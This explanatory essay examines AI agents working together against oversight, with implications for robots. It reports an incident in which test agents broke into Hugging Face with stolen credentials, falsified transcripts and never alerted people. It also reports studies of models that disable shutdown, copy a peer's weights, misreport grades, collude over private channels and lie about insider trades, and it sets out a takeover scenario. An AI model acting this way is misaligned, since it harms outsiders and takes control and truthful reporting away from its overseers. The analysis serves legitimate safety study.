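Some agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and once another agent had confirmed this, hundreds stopped their other work and joined in. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part, some only briefly, and about 700 agents joined in all. They split the work into "lanes", and a few agents assigned the others. Early on 12 July most of them suddenly stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and the attack then wound down.

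Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour and label the reasons it found for joining. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials that agents could share | 66 |
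| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the task was about | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The model classified about 60 of the 100 as mainly wanting to understand the scorer, and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely, so small differences between the numbers mean little, but the gap between 97 and 21 is large enough to take seriously. Some agents showed loyalty to other agents, but for most of the joiners it was not an evident reason for attacking Hugging Face.

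Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. The agent that became its main coordinator thought old records might contain something new, noted that it had plenty of budget, and wrote that it could "help broader ecosystem". None of the reasons in the table is about harming people or escaping human control.

### What they did about people

The agents knew they had gone beyond their task. Many wrote that nobody had authorised them to touch Hugging Face, and some asked whether it was ethical, but very few stopped. One gave the usual excuse: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

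One agent did refuse, deciding to stay away after it noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets. Another obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It did not use the key because of the ethical risk, but it went on using stolen credentials.

A third agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent because the email might be manipulative. Another agent, which had been looking for ways into Hugging Face, vetoed the email as unwanted contact with a stranger, and the third agent complied. The veto shows that ethical limits could still work inside the group. It is less reassuring that the agent took its ethical question to the other hacking agents rather than to a person.

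A search of all the transcripts found that only three to six agents considered alerting a person to what was going on, and none did. Some thought it was not their job. Others saw no easy way to do it but did not look for one, although these agents had been very persistent in looking for other things. A few raised the alarm on the message board instead.

This is bad news for anyone who relies on one AI agent to report the others. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had even a 1% chance of alerting someone, at least one would almost certainly have done so. Either the true chance was lower, or the agents, nearly all of them copies of one model, did not decide independently. But OpenAI had not designed the test to encourage reporting, so the incident cannot show what the agents would have done with an obvious way to report the others and a reason to do so.

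The investigation found that the agents worked hard on falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small falsified entries. Where the agents wrote down a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. They also often thought about getting past automated security checks, but they rarely wrote about evading people. The clearest cases of that involved misleading descriptions on malicious material they sent to Hugging Face. CBS News describes the agents as hiding their tracks from human researchers, which doesn't quite match these findings. Still, people read the same transcripts, so a false entry would mislead them too, whatever its purpose.

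### How far to trust the record

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. After the second visit, they still had transcripts for only a minority of the activity. They received a nearly complete set on the third visit, and only then discovered that some agents had falsified entries.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also admit they worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their claims.

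A more unusual problem is that the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that directed about 5% of the attackers. They did this because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one summary, it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators cannot rule out that it lied to them.

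Despite these weaknesses, the count of messages is reliable because it comes from the board itself, but judgements about motive are less reliable. The investigators fear that the model made the agents' reasoning look too innocent and their coordination too impressive. The finding that agents seldom thought about evading people is probably the most vulnerable to this bias, because it depends on the model detecting and reporting deception.

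### Was it an alliance?

The agents on the board met the definition of an alliance. They knew they were dealing with other agents, they shared the goal of beating the scorer, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

The agents worked together and harmed Hugging Face, but this was not the kind of alliance against humans that people usually fear. They were like burglars who break into a school to find out how exams are marked, but have no quarrel with teachers as such. The manager was looking for a possible connection between the company's systems and the ExploitGym software. When other agents found none, it seems to have stopped, whereas an agent seeking power for its own sake would have had every reason to stay. However, the manager's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.

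It is harder to say whether they did it on their own. No person told them to set up the board, but one researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Agents that reached the board found requests and assignments there, and may have treated them as instructions. If so, they were applying teamwork that OpenAI had taught them in a place where it was not wanted. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

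It also matters whether the agents were really separate parties. David Scott Krueger's comparison with a bee colony fits how quickly nearly all of them joined the attack, but it fits the rest of their behaviour less well. The agents argued, pressured each other, broke agreements and in one case refused to take part, although nearly all of them were copies of one model. Their different tasks, budgets and memories were enough to make them behave more like the staff of a disorganised company than like a single mind.

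Robots could get into a similar situation. A fleet that runs on one model may share a server for maps and updates, and its owner will sometimes assign impossible jobs, such as delivering a pallet to a loading bay that no longer exists. If the model is as persistent as OpenAI's and a robot has no easy way to report that a job is impossible, an obvious next step is for it to ask the other robots for help.

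A company can start tens of thousands of software agents in a day, while robots have to be built in a factory. An agent that sacrifices its run stops, but a robot that did the same might leave a heavy machine in an aisle where staff would trip over it. Hundreds of agents changed projects within hours on 11 July, but hundreds of robots could not cross a city that quickly or without being noticed.

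### An alarmed reading and a calmer one

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, was alarmed by the attack. She thinks it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cases of cheating that were public six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test to make it pass.

In the rest of Cotra's scenario, agents set up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers and weaken the systems meant to detect it. The company keeps supplying computing power and building better models, which join the hidden group. As the company hands over more of its work to its models, the group gains control of how the next ones are built. Governments and armed forces may by then depend on the models too. Cotra thinks that within six months of the report, the most advanced agents will probably be capable of the first step, setting up the hidden operation.

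She accepts that the agents in July were not trying very hard to hide, but she worries that they could easily have done so if their target had been a human investigation instead of an automated scorer. The next group might leave much less evidence.

On a less alarming reading, the agents were trying too hard to pass a test, and better tests and better isolation would remove most of the problem. OpenAI gave very persistent agents broken tasks, switched off some of the filters on a hacking test and left a service through which they could communicate. Krueger, who is himself alarmed, told CBS News that this was like taking the handcuffs off a group of prisoners to see how they behave. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute describes a swarm as something that divides up work, leaves notes for the next agent and tries another way when blocked. Agents can do all of this without any wish to be free of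 people.

The calmer reading explains the agents' motives better. Almost everything they wrote about their aims concerned the scorer, and Cotra's "more than halfway" is an impression, since nobody knows how to measure that distance. Her scenario requires agents to share a goal that lasts beyond the test, and the record contains no evidence of such a goal. That is only slightly reassuring, because the investigators were not asked to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

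But the calmer reading makes the problem sound too easy to fix, because people often give impossible instructions without realizing it. The agents had also been setting up message boards for about two months, so this wasn't an isolated incident. Nor does that reading explain the volunteers. An agent trying hard to pass its own test would have little reason to give up its chance so that a stranger could pass.

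What people should expect from the next group of agents depends heavily on whether agents help each other because of their training, their situation or something more general about these models. An obvious test would be to run the same agents again with tasks they can solve, or to give them a reporting channel, but OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it.

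## Do AI systems protect or favour one another in experiments?

We cannot tell from the record of the Hugging Face attack why the agents helped each other, but experiments can test some possible reasons. Researchers can tell a model that another AI has been a good or bad colleague, replace that AI with a person, or give two agents a private channel, and see how behaviour changes.

### Covering for a colleague

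Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, put eight models in situations where doing their job properly would lead to another model's shutdown. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three Chinese models, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All eight sometimes protected the other model against their instructions, which Potter and colleagues call peer-preservation.

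*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an earlier version of the study with seven models. The scenarios took place at an invented company called OpenBrain. In one, the model had to grade another agent whose financial data showed steady losses. The company's guidelines required a C, which meant the agent would be shut down. In others, the model scored 20 of the other agent's answers against a pass mark, or tidied up a server that the company was about to retire. That server held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

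Nobody told the model to protect its peer. It learned about the peer from a company file, from the file and its instructions together, or from a summary of its own memories. The record of the peer included a trust score out of ten, according to *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the online forum LessWrong. The score was 9.5 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one.

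Potter and colleagues counted four kinds of misbehaviour: misreporting the peer's performance, disabling the shutdown mechanism, behaving properly only when people seemed to be watching, and copying the peer's weights to another server. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and its Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. These are peak rates for particular combinations of model, behaviour and setting, and the averages are lower.

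Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly. It refused tasks that would lead to the peer's shutdown, called them "unethical", and argued that the peer deserved an appeal first. An owner who wanted the peer shut down would still face a refusal, but would know the reason for it.

All seven models in the earlier version protected even peers that had been uncooperative to some degree, though they protected trusted peers much more. A peer's presence also made most models more likely to resist their own shutdown.

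This complicates Drexler's plan to prevent collusion, which relies on AI systems finding fault with one another. In Yudkowsky's example, the designer had to offer the checker half the universe in exchange for its approval. The models at OpenBrain covered for another model without being offered anything or communicating with it during the task.

### Does the result hold up?

The replication reran five of the eight models, with about 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and peer. In most scenarios, the models again gave more protection to peers with better records. The effect sizes were less stable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

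Potter and colleagues then reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged setup, and they too got results that differed from their published ones. The replicators suspect that Google had changed something in the service, which outsiders cannot check. The striking 99.7% figure came from this model, whose results are the hardest to reproduce.

The amount of reasoning a model did before acting also affected how often it protected its peers, but the effect varied by model. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect them more often, but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 do so less often. Cleverer or more thoughtful models are not necessarily more likely to protect each other.

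A reader of the replication complained that the results were very hard to interpret without the raw transcripts. This is reasonable because another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged some of the behaviour, including the misleading assessments and the refusals. The replicators checked 50 of its scores by hand. The counts of disabled shutdown mechanisms and copied weights are more reliable because they come directly from records of what the models did.

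### Solidarity, kindness or imitation?

*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". They also consider role-playing and patterns learned from human writing. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that her team does not know the cause.

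The most worrying explanation is solidarity. A model loyal to AI as such should do more for another AI than for a person. To test this, the replicators replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the history of cooperation the same. Across the four models they tested, they found no significant difference between the AI and human versions.

So a model that inflates another AI's score would probably do the same for a human colleague. This looks more like siding with a colleague against management than with machines against people. But with only 50 trials on each side and rates near one half, the margin of error on a single comparison is about 20 percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest preference for AI.

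An aversion to causing harm fits the human result and explains why models protected peers that had treated them badly, but it does not by itself explain why they did more for peers that had treated them well. Imitation explains both, because human writing often describes people who cover for a friend at work and are slower to do so for someone they dislike, and a model trained on that writing may repeat this pattern.

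None of these controls separates kindness from imitation, and the two may not be fully distinct in a language model. Another useful control would replace the peer with something valuable that few people would pity, such as a spreadsheet that had saved the company a lot of work. If models rescued the spreadsheet as often as the AI, they might simply be reluctant to discard useful things.

Confusion about the task explains the larger models' behaviour poorly, though it would be the least alarming explanation. The replicators used GPT-4.1-mini to classify Kimi K2.5's written reasoning. In 99% of the transcripts where Kimi misbehaved, its reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. Kimi had therefore not overlooked the conflict in those cases, although the reasons it wrote down may not be what caused its behaviour.

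Confusion may explain more of this behaviour in small models. The replicators tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, and the smaller ones generally showed more peer-preservation, though the trend was uneven. The smallest often didn't read its memories, which described its relationship with the peer. It read them in about 46% of runs, and a one-sentence reminder raised that to 99%. Without the reminder, many of its apparent acts of loyalty would have occurred when it had no information about the relationship.

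Safety training may be another cause, if it teaches a model too broad an idea of harm. Kahn points out that Anthropic promises in Claude's constitution to try to preserve the weights of retired models, although the constitution contains no instruction for Claude to protect other AI systems. The replicators looked for the origin of the behaviour in OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. The rates of the four kinds of misbehaviour added up to 16.3% after the first stage they could test, 17.5% after the next and 15.1% in the finished model.

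The later training stages therefore changed the form of the behaviour in OLMo but did not create it. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only when observed rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who measured only the copying would have thought the training had fixed most of the problem.

Overall, the evidence fits a general reluctance to harm a colleague, probably learned from human writing, better than it fits loyalty to AI. The difference may not matter much to someone trying to retire a faulty machine, but it matters more for predicting an alliance, because a model with no special loyalty to other machines might protect a person from them just as readily.

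### Giving two agents a private channel

A single model can cover for another, but collusion requires at least two models working together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion as one of three ways groups of AI systems can go wrong. The others are miscoordination, in which systems share a goal but get in each other's way, and conflict, in which they pursue different goals at each other's expense. Making machines worse at working together would not make them safe, because two delivery robots that fail to cooperate at a crossing can also injure someone.

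In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents collude when merely given the opportunity. Their agents worked in teams on tasks such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings and moving patients through hospitals. Two agents in each team shared a channel the others could not read. Some pairs kept their ordinary cooperative instructions, while others were told to maximise their own combined score. The researchers compared both kinds of team with teams that had only a public channel.

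The researchers measured collusion in both the agents' actions and their messages. For actions, they calculated how far each agent fell short of the best result it could have got, given what everyone else chose. The pair's advantage is the others' average shortfall minus the pair's own. If the others fell short by 12 points on average and the pair by 5, the advantage would be 7. For messages, a language model gave the conversation a collusion score from 0 to 5.

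| Change compared with a public channel only | Pairs told to favour themselves | Pairs with ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 15 of 19 models | 11 of 19 models |
| The collusion score rose by at least 1 | 15 of 19 models | 2 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when given a private channel, even if nobody asks them to. The count of 11 out of 19 is weak support for this. If the channel had no effect and the differences were random, each model would still have about an even chance of landing above zero, and at least 11 would do so about a third of the time. The result for the pairs told to favour themselves is much more convincing, because at least 15 would land above zero by chance only about 1% of the time.

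The messages support the same conclusion. In the researchers' example of a pair with ordinary instructions, one agent tells the other which job it is taking and suggests they "avoid duplicates and cover more ground", as a good colleague might. In the other example, the agent proposes steering the rest of the team towards the heavy work so that the pair can avoid it. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra communication channel, and two agents that talk more may simply coordinate better.

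Agents told to collude were often bad at it. They agreed on a plan in private messages but then chose actions that did not carry it out, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Some tried to sway the rest of the team by claiming authority or trading favours. In the worst cases, this more than doubled the pair's shortfall because both colluders went for the same attractive job. False advice that sounded helpful worked more consistently.

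A pair's success also depended on its members' positions. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually got what they wanted, while pairs of ordinary departments often failed because they could do little to anyone else. The same would probably hold for robots in a building. A machine that controls the lift or the charging points could help a conspiracy more than ten that mop floors, so it makes sense for owners with limited time to watch that machine first.

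### Are teams worse than single agents?

Agents may behave worse in a group even if they do not set out to collude. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Collude* using insider trading, which means trading shares using information the public does not have. An agent managing a company's investments learned of an unannounced merger. It had to decide whether to trade, report its reasons, and then answer a manager who asked whether it had known about the merger.

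In the team version, one agent gathered information, a second recommended what to do, and a third made the trade and wrote the report. None of the agents was told to use the secret, hide it or coordinate a lie. Across seven models, single agents made the illegal trade in 35.4% of runs and teams in 68.2%. Single agents lied throughout the questioning in 31.0% of runs and teams in 62.2%.

The team lied more mainly because it traded more often. Dividing the figures shows that, after trading, a single agent kept up the lie about 88% of the time and a team about 91%. One plausible reason the team traded more often is that splitting the job also split the responsibility. The first agent only passed on what it knew, the second only gave advice, and the third, which made the decision, received the secret as a colleague's recommendation.

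The experiment used older models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, and the averages include runs in which the instructions told the agents to be ruthless or put them under severe pressure. But even teams instructed to act ethically kept up the lie in 80% of runs when the organisation's survival was threatened. Onyame and colleagues reduced this to 3% by training the models further on general examples of honesty, none of which involved trading. The dishonesty therefore did not come from a fixed loyalty between the agents.

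### High prices without a pact

Pricing programs show how tacit collusion can arise. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, and each uses a program to set its price every day. Each shop earns 10 a day if both charge a high price, and 6 if both charge a low price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 that day and its rival earns 2.

A program earns more on any single day by undercutting the other. But if each has learned to answer a price cut with two days of low prices, a program that cuts its price earns 15 + 6 + 6 = 27 over three days, when it would have earned 30 by leaving the price alone. Both programs therefore do best by keeping the price high, and customers pay more without any agreement having been made.

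In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can find such strategies by trial and error. Each program in their simulated market tried different prices and gradually favoured the most profitable ones. The programs consistently learned to charge more than they would have under competition. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones. The programs had no way to communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude.

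Those programs needed a very long period of practice in an unchanging market, which real shops could hardly provide. Language models seem to need much less. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in a similar simulation, and the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small, apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high the prices went. A shopkeeper could therefore cause this behaviour without knowing it.

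Competition law in many countries requires an agreement, so tacitly coordinated pricing is hard to prosecute. Tacit coordination among robots could be just as hard to prove. Robots from two rival delivery companies might each learn that when they enter certain streets, the other company's robots crowd the pavement outside their depot. Each fleet would then stay on its own side of town, leaving residents with one slow and expensive service. An investigator would find no conspiracy in the robots' messages and would have to look at delivery times and prices instead.

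### From invented companies to working machines

An experiment measures how often a model does something once it is in a particular situation. How often this will happen in real use also depends on how often the situation arises. Suppose a model protects its peer half the time when an honest report would lead to a shutdown, but only one task in 10,000 involves such a choice. The model would then misbehave in one task out of 20,000, which is still 50 cases a day for a company that runs a million tasks a day.

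Records from ordinary use are a useful check on experiments, but they rarely isolate cases of one AI protecting another. Rogelberg reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analysed 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems and found 698 cases of deception or of acting against the user's intentions. That is about four cases per thousand transcripts. The count covers all kinds of misbehaviour, so it does not show how often one AI was protecting another.

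Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test, and the fictional company's name, OpenBrain, could give the test away. Song's team partly addressed this by repeating the copying scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, software that many companies use to run agents. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the peer's weights there too. This makes it less likely that the result depends on laboratory software, although the company and the peer were still fictional.

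The experiments on collusion also leave out conditions that matter in practice. Most of the teams in *COLOSSEUM* ran on a single model and made only one round of decisions. Robots from several makers that share a building for years would have time to learn each other's habits, as the pricing programs did. Nobody has run an experiment like that for long enough to know what they would do.

None of these studies used robots, and some of their results apply to robots better than others. The results on copying weights apply mainly to data centres. The results on false assessments apply easily to robots, because a model that inspects robots writes much the same kind of report as one that grades software. People could be hurt if such a model passed a robotic forklift with worn brakes because the two had worked well together.

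An owner can test for this by giving the inspecting model a robot with a known fault, describing the robot as helpful in half the trials and uncooperative in the rest, and counting how often the model reports the fault. If it reports the fault less often when the robot is described as helpful, a person should inspect the brakes instead.

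## Is a robot's independence designed, and can it be disabled?

An owner who reassigns brake inspections from a model to a person reduces the model's independence with a single decision. People who are relaxed about robots tend to think that all robot independence can be taken back this way, because someone chose to grant it.

### Servants that people own

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) argued that people design, make, own and operate robots, and that no robot would exist without deliberate human decisions. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own, and she thought it would be wrong to build a robot that deserved to be treated as a person. People determine a robot's goals directly, or by specifying its intelligence or how it acquires that intelligence. She wrote that an autonomous robot has its own motives and its own way of making decisions,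 but that people choose the motives and design the decision-making. An owner who is tired of a robot "can just turn it off".

A robot's independence is designed to the extent that it depends on the robot's body and permissions. The maker decides whether a kitchen robot has a microphone, how hard its hand can grip, whether it can unlock the front door and whether it may spend the owner's money. A robot without arms cannot pick a lock, however well its model reasons about locks.

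Bryson's claim is weaker for goals, because "determine" can mean choosing a result or only causing it. A brewer determines how a beer tastes by choosing the grain, yeast and temperature, but the beer may still turn out sour. Specifying how a machine learns is more like brewing than like writing a list of orders. Bryson is mostly concerned with responsibility, and her case there is strong, since a company that trained a robot should not get to blame the robot. But the company can be fully responsible for the robot's behaviour without having predicted it.

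In one example, she wrote that a robot cannot be frustrated unless someone gives it goals it cannot meet, and that its makers can have it treat frustration as a planning puzzle instead of a cause of distress. The OpenAI agents with impossible tasks treated the obstacle as a puzzle, much as she recommends, and that led them to Hugging Face.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to rule?

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, but does not supply the goal. Humans got their goals from natural selection, which favoured apes that survived and dominated their rivals. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they have no survival instinct unless someone gives them one.

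Zador and LeCun note that intelligence and dominance do not always go together even in animals, which did evolve. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He compares fearing clever machines to fearing that jet planes, which fly better than eagles, will start carrying off cattle.

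They are right that intelligence alone does not make a machine want power, as the chess program shows. But training, as Goldstein argues, can produce goals that nobody wrote down, just as natural selection can. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of people who want power. Even without a survival instinct, a machine might avoid being switched off because it could not finish its task afterwards. So a drive to dominate is not inevitable, but a machine could have one without having evolved.

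Pinker also argues that the usual disaster stories are self-refuting. People would have to be clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and the machine would have to be brilliant but still misunderstand what people wanted. The July attack does not refute him, because he was writing about machines far beyond today's, but it fits his argument poorly. OpenAI was testing its agents when the trouble started, and many of them understood quite well that people would not have approved but carried on.

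Pinker's answer to the worry about a malevolent computer that nobody can switch off is "Don't build one." This is good advice, and by giving it he concedes that whether a machine has a working off switch depends on the people who build it.

### Levels of autonomy

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, thinks builders have usually chosen well how much independence to give robots. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Why fully autonomous robot cars hail from the 20th century*, he says that human judgement tempered the machine's autonomy in every one of the 30 to 40 examples in his book on robots. He calls full autonomy an old idea and considers collaboration between people and robots the real frontier.

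Mindell explains in MIT News' *Robots and us* that Apollo's engineers first expected to automate the flights to the Moon completely and carry the astronauts as passengers. But partly because the astronauts objected, the final computer system let them control the landing. Soviet spacecraft of the period were more automated, which Mindell attributes mainly to less advanced technology. Builders of deep-sea submersibles also expected to make them fully automatic, but found that they worked better with even a little communication with people.

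Mindell uses a scale of automation from 1 to 10 based on the work of his MIT colleague Tom Sheridan. In the best-known version, a machine at level 5 carries out a plan if a person approves it, one at level 6 gives the person a limited time to object, and one at level 10 decides everything and ignores people. Mindell wants engineers to aim for a "perfect five", meaning flexible cooperation that people can adjust, not a fixed setting. Hathaway's review of Mindell's book, also titled *Our Robots, Ourselves*, lists the questions he thinks people should ask about any robot, including where the people are, who they are, and what they are doing and when.

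Those questions are useful even for impressive new machines. In 2026, a humanoid in Beijing ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. But Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that it followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a support crew behind it.

Mindell's forecast for cars has held up less well. He expected fully driverless cars only in places such as campuses and military bases, but companies now use them to carry paying passengers through ordinary city traffic. These companies still employ people to help cars that run into trouble from a distance, so he could fairly count this as autonomy with people in it. But those people are further away and do less than the ones in his book. His examples are good evidence that the level of autonomy is a choice, but companies may not keep choosing level five when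 level ten is cheaper.

### What people can disable

An owner can reduce a robot's independence in several ways, but most of them leave more of the robot's functions running than the owner might expect.

| What people disable | What stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| All power to the robot | Movement, sensing and any model on board | Any model in a data centre |
| Movement | Arms, legs and wheels | Cameras, speech, planning and messages |
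| Network access | Messages, updates and any remote model | Whatever runs on board |
| A tool, such as control of the doors | That way of acting | Every other way of getting the same result |
| Permission to act unapproved | Actions that no person has agreed to | Planning, and influence over the person who approves |
| Extended reasoning mode | Long written working before each answer | The rest of the model's ability to reason |

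Cutting the network can have opposite effects on two robots that look identical, depending on where their models run. A robot whose model runs in a data centre loses access to it and falls back on whatever simple program its maker installed. If the model runs inside the robot, the robot keeps operating, and the owner can no longer send it a command to stop.

A model can disobey an instruction that limits its use of tools and permissions, such as not to open the medicine cabinet. The limit is harder to get around if separate software checks every command before it reaches the motors and rejects any that would open the cabinet. But such checks cover only the routes that someone thought to block, and nobody had thought to block the service that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

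Withdrawing a robot's permission halfway through a job is difficult because stopping midway may create a new danger. For example, a robot that is lifting a patient out of bed should not freeze with the patient in the air. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault, because a robot can be acting safely but without permission. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers agree in advance how the robot should leave each task, then withdraw permission at random moments and check whether it follows the plan.

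The extended reasoning mode in the table is the closest thing to a switch for independent reasoning. Many models have this mode, which lets them write out their working at length before they answer. With it off, a model still works out what to do next, though often less well. Turning it off does not reliably make a model safer, since more reasoning had opposite effects on different models in the peer-preservation experiments. It also removes the written working, from which investigators learned much of what they know about the July attack.

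### How an emergency stop works

For ordinary factory robots, people solved the problem of the off switch long ago. Engineers distinguish three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Glossary* defines for the company's own robot arms:

- In a category 0 stop, the robot loses power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swerve off its planned path.
- In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps its power while it slows down along its planned path, and loses it once it is standing still.
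- A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards.

A category 1 stop is better for an arm holding a pan of hot oil, but it requires the motors and their controller to keep working for a moment longer. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the robot exceeds a safety limit or part of the safety system fails, because relying on the controller may then be unwise. ABB, another large manufacturer, lets installers choose category 0 or 1 for the emergency stop, according to *Safety manual for robot*.

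The button works regardless of what is directing the arm, because it acts on the power supply or a simple controller. An arm directed by a highly capable model would stop just as fast as one that repeats the same weld all day, so people who say "just turn it off" are right about these arms.

### When cutting the power makes things worse

A robot arm bolted to the floor stays in place when it loses power, but a humanoid needs power to stay upright. Aaron Prather, who chaired a study group on humanoids for the engineering body IEEE, told MIT Technology Review that the red stop button used on traditional robots cannot work the same way on a humanoid, because the robot would probably fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, might be more dangerous on a walking humanoid than the hazard that prompted it.

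Digit, a warehouse robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs 65 kilograms. Some newer humanoids weigh nearly 90 kilograms. A rigid pole of Digit's height, falling from a five-degree lean, hits the ground after about 1.3 seconds, and its top lands at about 26 kilometres per hour. This is only a rough guide because a humanoid's joints would fold, but someone standing next to the robot would have about a second to get out of the way.

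Makers are trying several ways to reduce the danger of a robot falling. Agility gives Digit a short time to reach a safe position before it switches off. During that time, Digit may let go of its load and get down on all fours. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, the founder of the German company Neura says its humanoid tries to regain its balance and, if it fails, collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. Dexmate, in California, avoids the problem by putting its robots on heavy wheeled bases.

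Existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not deal with the hazards of machines that balance, according to the British standards body BSI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard for industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at an American automation trade association, describes the work in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (roughly, "Making safety standards for humanoids: ISO talks get going in earnest"). More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and they hope to publish it in about May 2028.

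Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who leads the working group, wants the standard to set the goal and let each designer decide how to reach it. That makes sense because robots differ so much in shape. But the draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it leaves out household robots, even though a home may contain a toddler who cannot move out of the way in a second.

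A balancing robot needs working software to stop safely. If the model that plans the robot's tasks also manages the stop, the off switch depends on the model it is supposed to control. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, wants to avoid this with protections that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter.

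Amit Goel of the chip company Nvidia seems to want something different. He told Mint's reporter that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" should communicate often. A safety system with data on what the robot is carrying could choose a better way to stop. Both men could have what they want if the safety system uses information from the model but can stop the robot without it. The model should not be able to use that information to prevent the safety system from stopping the robot.

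### Robots that say no

Some engineers give robots more independence on purpose, because a robot that obeys every order is dangerous too. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz give examples in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*. In one, a care robot takes an elderly woman to the park, where she falls asleep on a bench. A prankster tells the robot to fetch him a pizza, and it obeys, leaving her alone in the park.

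Briggs and Scheutz gave a small Nao robot a checklist to go through before it carried out an order. It checked whether it knew how to do the task, was physically able to do it, and could do it now. It also checked whether its relationship to the speaker obliged it to obey, and whether the order would break any ethical rule or damage the robot needlessly. When the speaker told it to walk off the edge of a table, it refused because there was no support ahead. When the speaker promised to catch it, it walked off.

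This kind of independence is harmless. The robot refused because engineers had programmed a check into it, which they could remove in minutes. The robot also couldn't judge whether the person would really catch it, so a malicious person could have broken it by lying.

Refusals can still weaken human control by changing what people are willing to order. In another experiment, Briggs and Scheutz had participants tell a Nao robot to knock down three towers of cans. The robot had just said it was proud of building one of them. When it obeyed at once, every participant ordered it to knock that tower down. When it protested and finally knelt and made sobbing noises, 12 of 23 left the tower standing, even though the robot would have obeyed the fourth time they asked.

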